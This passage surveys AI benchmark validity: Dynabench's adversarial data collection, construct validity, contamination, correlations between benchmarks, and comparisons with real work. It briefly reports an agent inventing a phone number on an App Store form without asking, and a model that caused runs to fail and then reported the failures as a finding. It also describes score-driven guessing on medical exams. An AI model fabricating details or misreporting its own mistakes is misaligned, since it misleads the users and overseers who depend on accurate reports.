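Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is visible in Adversarial NLI. Workers wrote the round 2 questions to fool RoBERTa. After both models had trained on round 1, RoBERTa scored 19.3% on round 2 and BERT scored 32.6%, which is no better than guessing. On MNLI, where nobody had selected the questions to defeat either model, RoBERTa scored 90.9% and BERT scored 86.3%.

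Bowman and Dahl feared that testing models only on examples that fooled a target model would reward developers for making models that are different without being better. A team could, for instance, avoid all of the target model's training text so that its own model would make different mistakes, which the test would not cover. Filtering also removes examples that test skills the target model has already mastered, so the test may not reveal that a later model is worse at one of them.

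Bowman and Dahl preferred to fix ordinary benchmarks by covering the full range of language a task requires, checking labels more carefully, using harder or many more examples, and adding separate tests for social bias. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and they estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They also saw a place for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. These competitions are closer to Dynabench's error rate than to its test sets, because people attack every system afresh instead of testing it on questions chosen to defeat another model.

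Bowman later called absolute scores on adversarial test sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made only of those mistakes, and a very similar model will also do badly, however capable both are. A careful human reader would also score 0% on a test made only of cases where they disagreed with the majority, as one checker did over the melee weapons. The scores of around 50% on Adversarial NLI therefore don't measure how often those models would misjudge ordinary text. Bowman treated the use of such tests to compare models as a separate question.

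### Does training on adversarial examples help?

Dynabench was also meant to produce better training data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a seven-month experiment that cost about $50,000. Of the 984 crowdworkers involved, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned $0.75 for every five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 each time they succeeded, meaning the model's answer had an F1 score below 40.

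The team then built three training sets of equal size. For each passage on which workers had fooled BERT, the first set contained the questions that succeeded, the second contained the same number of random questions from the group trying to fool BERT, and the third contained the same number from the group with no model. The team trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, then repeated the process with the questions aimed at ELECTRA. The table shows RoBERTa's results with about 11,300 training questions of each kind.

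| F1 score, by test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written against BiDAF | 55.0 | 61.9 |
| Earlier questions written against BERT | 32.1 | 42.5 |
| Earlier questions written against RoBERTa | 23.4 | 32.2 |
| SQuAD | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 61.9 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical text) | 59.7 | 51.0 |
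| DROP (reasoning over paragraphs) | 38.9 | 46.8 |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on varied outside data. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets when it was trained on ordinary questions instead. DROP was often an exception, but its creators had also required workers to write questions that a model got wrong. On Natural Questions, which supplied the passages for the experiment, the two kinds of training generally gave similar results.

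The workers' choice of questions may explain this. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among the same number of ordinary questions. BERT may have been good at finding dates, which would have given workers paid to fool it a reason to stop asking for them. This is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl had predicted, and it would affect a test set as much as a training set. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model also usually produced worse training data than choosing questions at random from the adversarial groups.

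Mixing in ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues had advised, solved part of the problem. Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set. RoBERTa then scored 52.0 on NewsQA when trained with the questions that had fooled BERT, 58.9 with the random adversarial ones, and 62.5 with the ordinary ones. On BioASQ, it scored slightly higher with the random adversarial questions (62.2) than with the ordinary ones (60.9). The experiment covered one task and models from 2018 to 2020, but random assignment makes it strong evidence that the method of writing the questions caused these differences.

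### What became of Dynabench

By 2022, Dynabench had grown from four tasks to 24 and collected 559,229 examples, according to Thrush and colleagues. Researchers could set up a new task with a short configuration file instead of months of programming. MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, took over the platform from Facebook and later merged its development with that of DataPerf, a project on measuring dataset quality.

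Some projects used Dynabench more for its leaderboards than for adversarial writing. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. The organizers chose Dynabench because it could accept new models after the contest ended. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* applied the original adversarial idea to image generators, using the platform for repeated rounds of attempts to make them produce harmful pictures. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page lists plans for three new Dynabench tasks a year and the goal of finding sustainable funding for the work.

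Some newer benchmarks also renew their questions but have a language model write them, which avoids much of the cost of human writers. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) introduced DyReMe, a medical benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to generate new diagnostic questions from existing datasets. The researchers turned 800 cases into 3,200 questions and tested 12 models on them. They excluded GPT-4.1 in case it recognized its own writing, although their checks had found no measurable effect. Dynabench's critics had a similar worry about the model that people wrote questions to fool.

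A more ambitious plan would automate the search for failures too. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other AI systems that act through a body, calls Dynabench the clearest precedent for this plan. Software would run the submitted systems, look for unusual failures, build new scenarios from them, check that the scenarios were valid, and release them in numbered versions of the benchmark. Systems tested on the same version would face the same scenarios. The survey lists as a risk that scores from different versions may not be comparable, so older systems would have to run again on each new release.

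## Whether benchmarks for large language models measure what they name and predict real work

Renewing a benchmark's questions, as Dynabench did, can keep it difficult but does not establish its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Many benchmarks for large language models have ambitious labels such as "reasoning" or "safety", and people who buy or regulate AI usually care more about the label than about the questions.

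*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to word problems) and a metric (exact match with the correct answer). A model's score depends partly on whether it gets the arithmetic right, whether the scoring program recognizes the form of its answer and whether the problems were in its training data, so the score can understate or overstate how well the model reasons.

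Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but they are more doubtful that its scores are evidence of general logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators said its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logic, so a single score can't show which of the two a model lacks.

### Can any dataset test general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A benchmark is likewise a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, while "language understanding" covers an open-ended range of situations. Raji and colleagues think that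 adding more tasks would not solve this problem, just as adding more rooms would not complete the museum.

Raji and colleagues use GLUE as their main language example. Its creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks for practical reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats, or scores that were already too high. They did not work from a theory of which skills make up language understanding. GLUE was entirely in English and, according to Raji and colleagues, did not explore pragmatics (how context affects what a speaker means) or test negation properly. Yet when DeBERTa passed the human baseline on GLUE's successor in 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

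Raji and colleagues do not object to benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech, where people can check whether the test resembles the job. Their argument also concerns what a score can establish by itself. Abilities might be so closely linked that scores on an arbitrary selection of tasks predict performance on the rest fairly well, but researchers would need data to show this.

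### What benchmark builders offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark builders justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the papers, excluded 77 more, and answered questions about each of the remaining 445.

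Only 53.4% of the papers in the review gave evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately on a sample of papers that two of them read. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

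Just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The omission matters most for small tests. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American high school math competition whose two exams in a given year have 30 questions between them. If a model can solve 80% of all questions of this kind, the standard error of its score on 30 of them is

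$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

so 95% of the time it will score somewhere between about 66% and 94%. Two equally good models could easily end up ten points apart.

Bean and colleagues use AIME to illustrate a different problem. Contestants can't use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. An AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues described in 2025 as a weakness of language models, though newer models may have overcome it.

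### Comparing benchmarks with each other

Psychologists check a test against other tests in two standard ways. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. For example, two thermometers should agree with each other more closely than either does with a barometer.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They then set aside four saturated benchmarks and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders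 are opposite.

The capability benchmarks converged but mostly did not discriminate. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues also checked individual questions with a standard model from educational testing, in which language model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

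where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. They compared giving each language model a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair with giving it a separate ability for each. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, a single ability predicted the answers almost as well.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and some of their correlations were close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad. But a model's good score on one bias test gives little reason to expect a good score on another. Two kinds of safety benchmark did behave as their designers intended, since models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

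How a benchmark was scored also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree even when their labels differed. When Desai and colleagues used shared labels and shared formats together to predict how well two benchmarks would agree, a shared format had about twice the effect of shared labels (0.275 compared with 0.138).

They looked more closely at BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be reasoning badly. To see which kind of test BBQ resembled more, Desai and colleagues compared its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks and its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring signs:

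$$\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}} = 0.15$$

The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ's accuracy score followed reasoning more closely than it followed other measures of bias. When companies release a commercial model, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark they report. A new model could therefore appear less biased only because it reasons better.

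The similarity between reasoning and knowledge rankings is harder to interpret because newer language models tend to be better at almost everything. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores would likewise correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both, even though the skills are different. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability, so their result doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing.

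In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) made a related adjustment for a model's release date, much as one might adjust for a child's age. The main analysis used public leaderboard data from July 6, 2026, and covered 96 model configurations (the same model can appear at several reasoning settings) and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or jobs that require using tools over many steps. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked release date. Adjusting for date lowered its share to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no drop. Under a rule fixed in advance, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

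Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. With the less accurate tree-based methods, the average predicted better than the factors.

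An average can therefore predict a lot while hiding differences that matter to a particular user. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

These results partly answer the criticism by Raji and colleagues, since scores on one arbitrary collection of tests predict scores on others, much as SQuAD scores predicted rankings on new text. But Desai and colleagues, like Zhu, compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks. Most benchmarks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and much real work has neither. Benchmark scores could therefore correlate with one another and still all fail to predict how well a model will do at work.

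### Leaked questions and practice on similar tasks

Contamination can raise a benchmark score without any gain in ability. If a fraction $c$ of the questions leaked into a model's training data and it now gets all of those right, while its accuracy on new questions is $a$, its expected score is

$$c + (1 - c)\,a$$

A model that can solve 60% of new questions will score 70% if a quarter of the test leaked into its training data and it answers all of those questions correctly. Real leaks are less clear-cut because a model may have memorized only part of an answer, or its training data may contain a reworded version of a question. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, and think contamination was the likely reason.

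Keeping the test questions private prevents direct copying, but developers can still train a model on similar tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This is easiest when a program can check the result, which also makes a task convenient for a benchmark. Some software platforms are now used for both training and benchmarking. Training on similar tasks may teach a skill that is useful elsewhere, in which case the higher score is deserved, but one can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

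Training for a score can also produce habits that are harmful in use. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 medical questions, each with four options. If it responds "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 80, but if it guesses, it can expect 85. Doctors need to know when an answer is uncertain, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that always guessing can raise a model's score on medical exams while making it worse at helping doctors decide what to do.

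### When benchmarks make a model look worse than it is

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using software, may fail because a website requires it to prove it is human or limits how many requests it can make. Cost is another constraint, since few evaluators can afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks. Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task while people study its work closely and help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

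For the first of these, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once through the agent's fault, when it lost track of where to find its login details. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

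Apple approved the app despite several problems, much as a benchmark can pass flawed work. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. The agent had also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the researchers discovered only by reading its logs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success shows that an agent can do a task but is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

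### Scores compared with results in use

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that developers should measure whether a system helps the people who use it. They define its utility as a change in what a person can do,

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

where $C$ is a set of measurements, such as the quality of the person's decisions or how much they remember later. A system could produce excellent answers and still have negative utility if people came to rely on it too much and lost skills of their own.

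Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which test results did not match usefulness in practice. The clearest example is a hospital program from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, which was not a language model, had done well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj also cite research on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, in which about 40% of the generated programs had security weaknesses. Coding benchmarks usually check whether a program works, so a model can score well on them while writing insecure code. Many of the 28 cases involve older systems. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, their collection can't show how often a good score is misleading.

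Epoch AI has compared current models' benchmark results with their performance on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

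This doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work unaided. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time ($0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$). Real requirements are not independent, but one serious mistake can still spoil a result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

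In November 2026, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

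The 46% applies only to work that researchers chose to hand over, and they may have kept for themselves the tasks they expected agents to fail. Longer tasks also needed more help. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, OpenAI reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The newsletter also says that OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

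Epoch's 65% also leaves out some work that models already do well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
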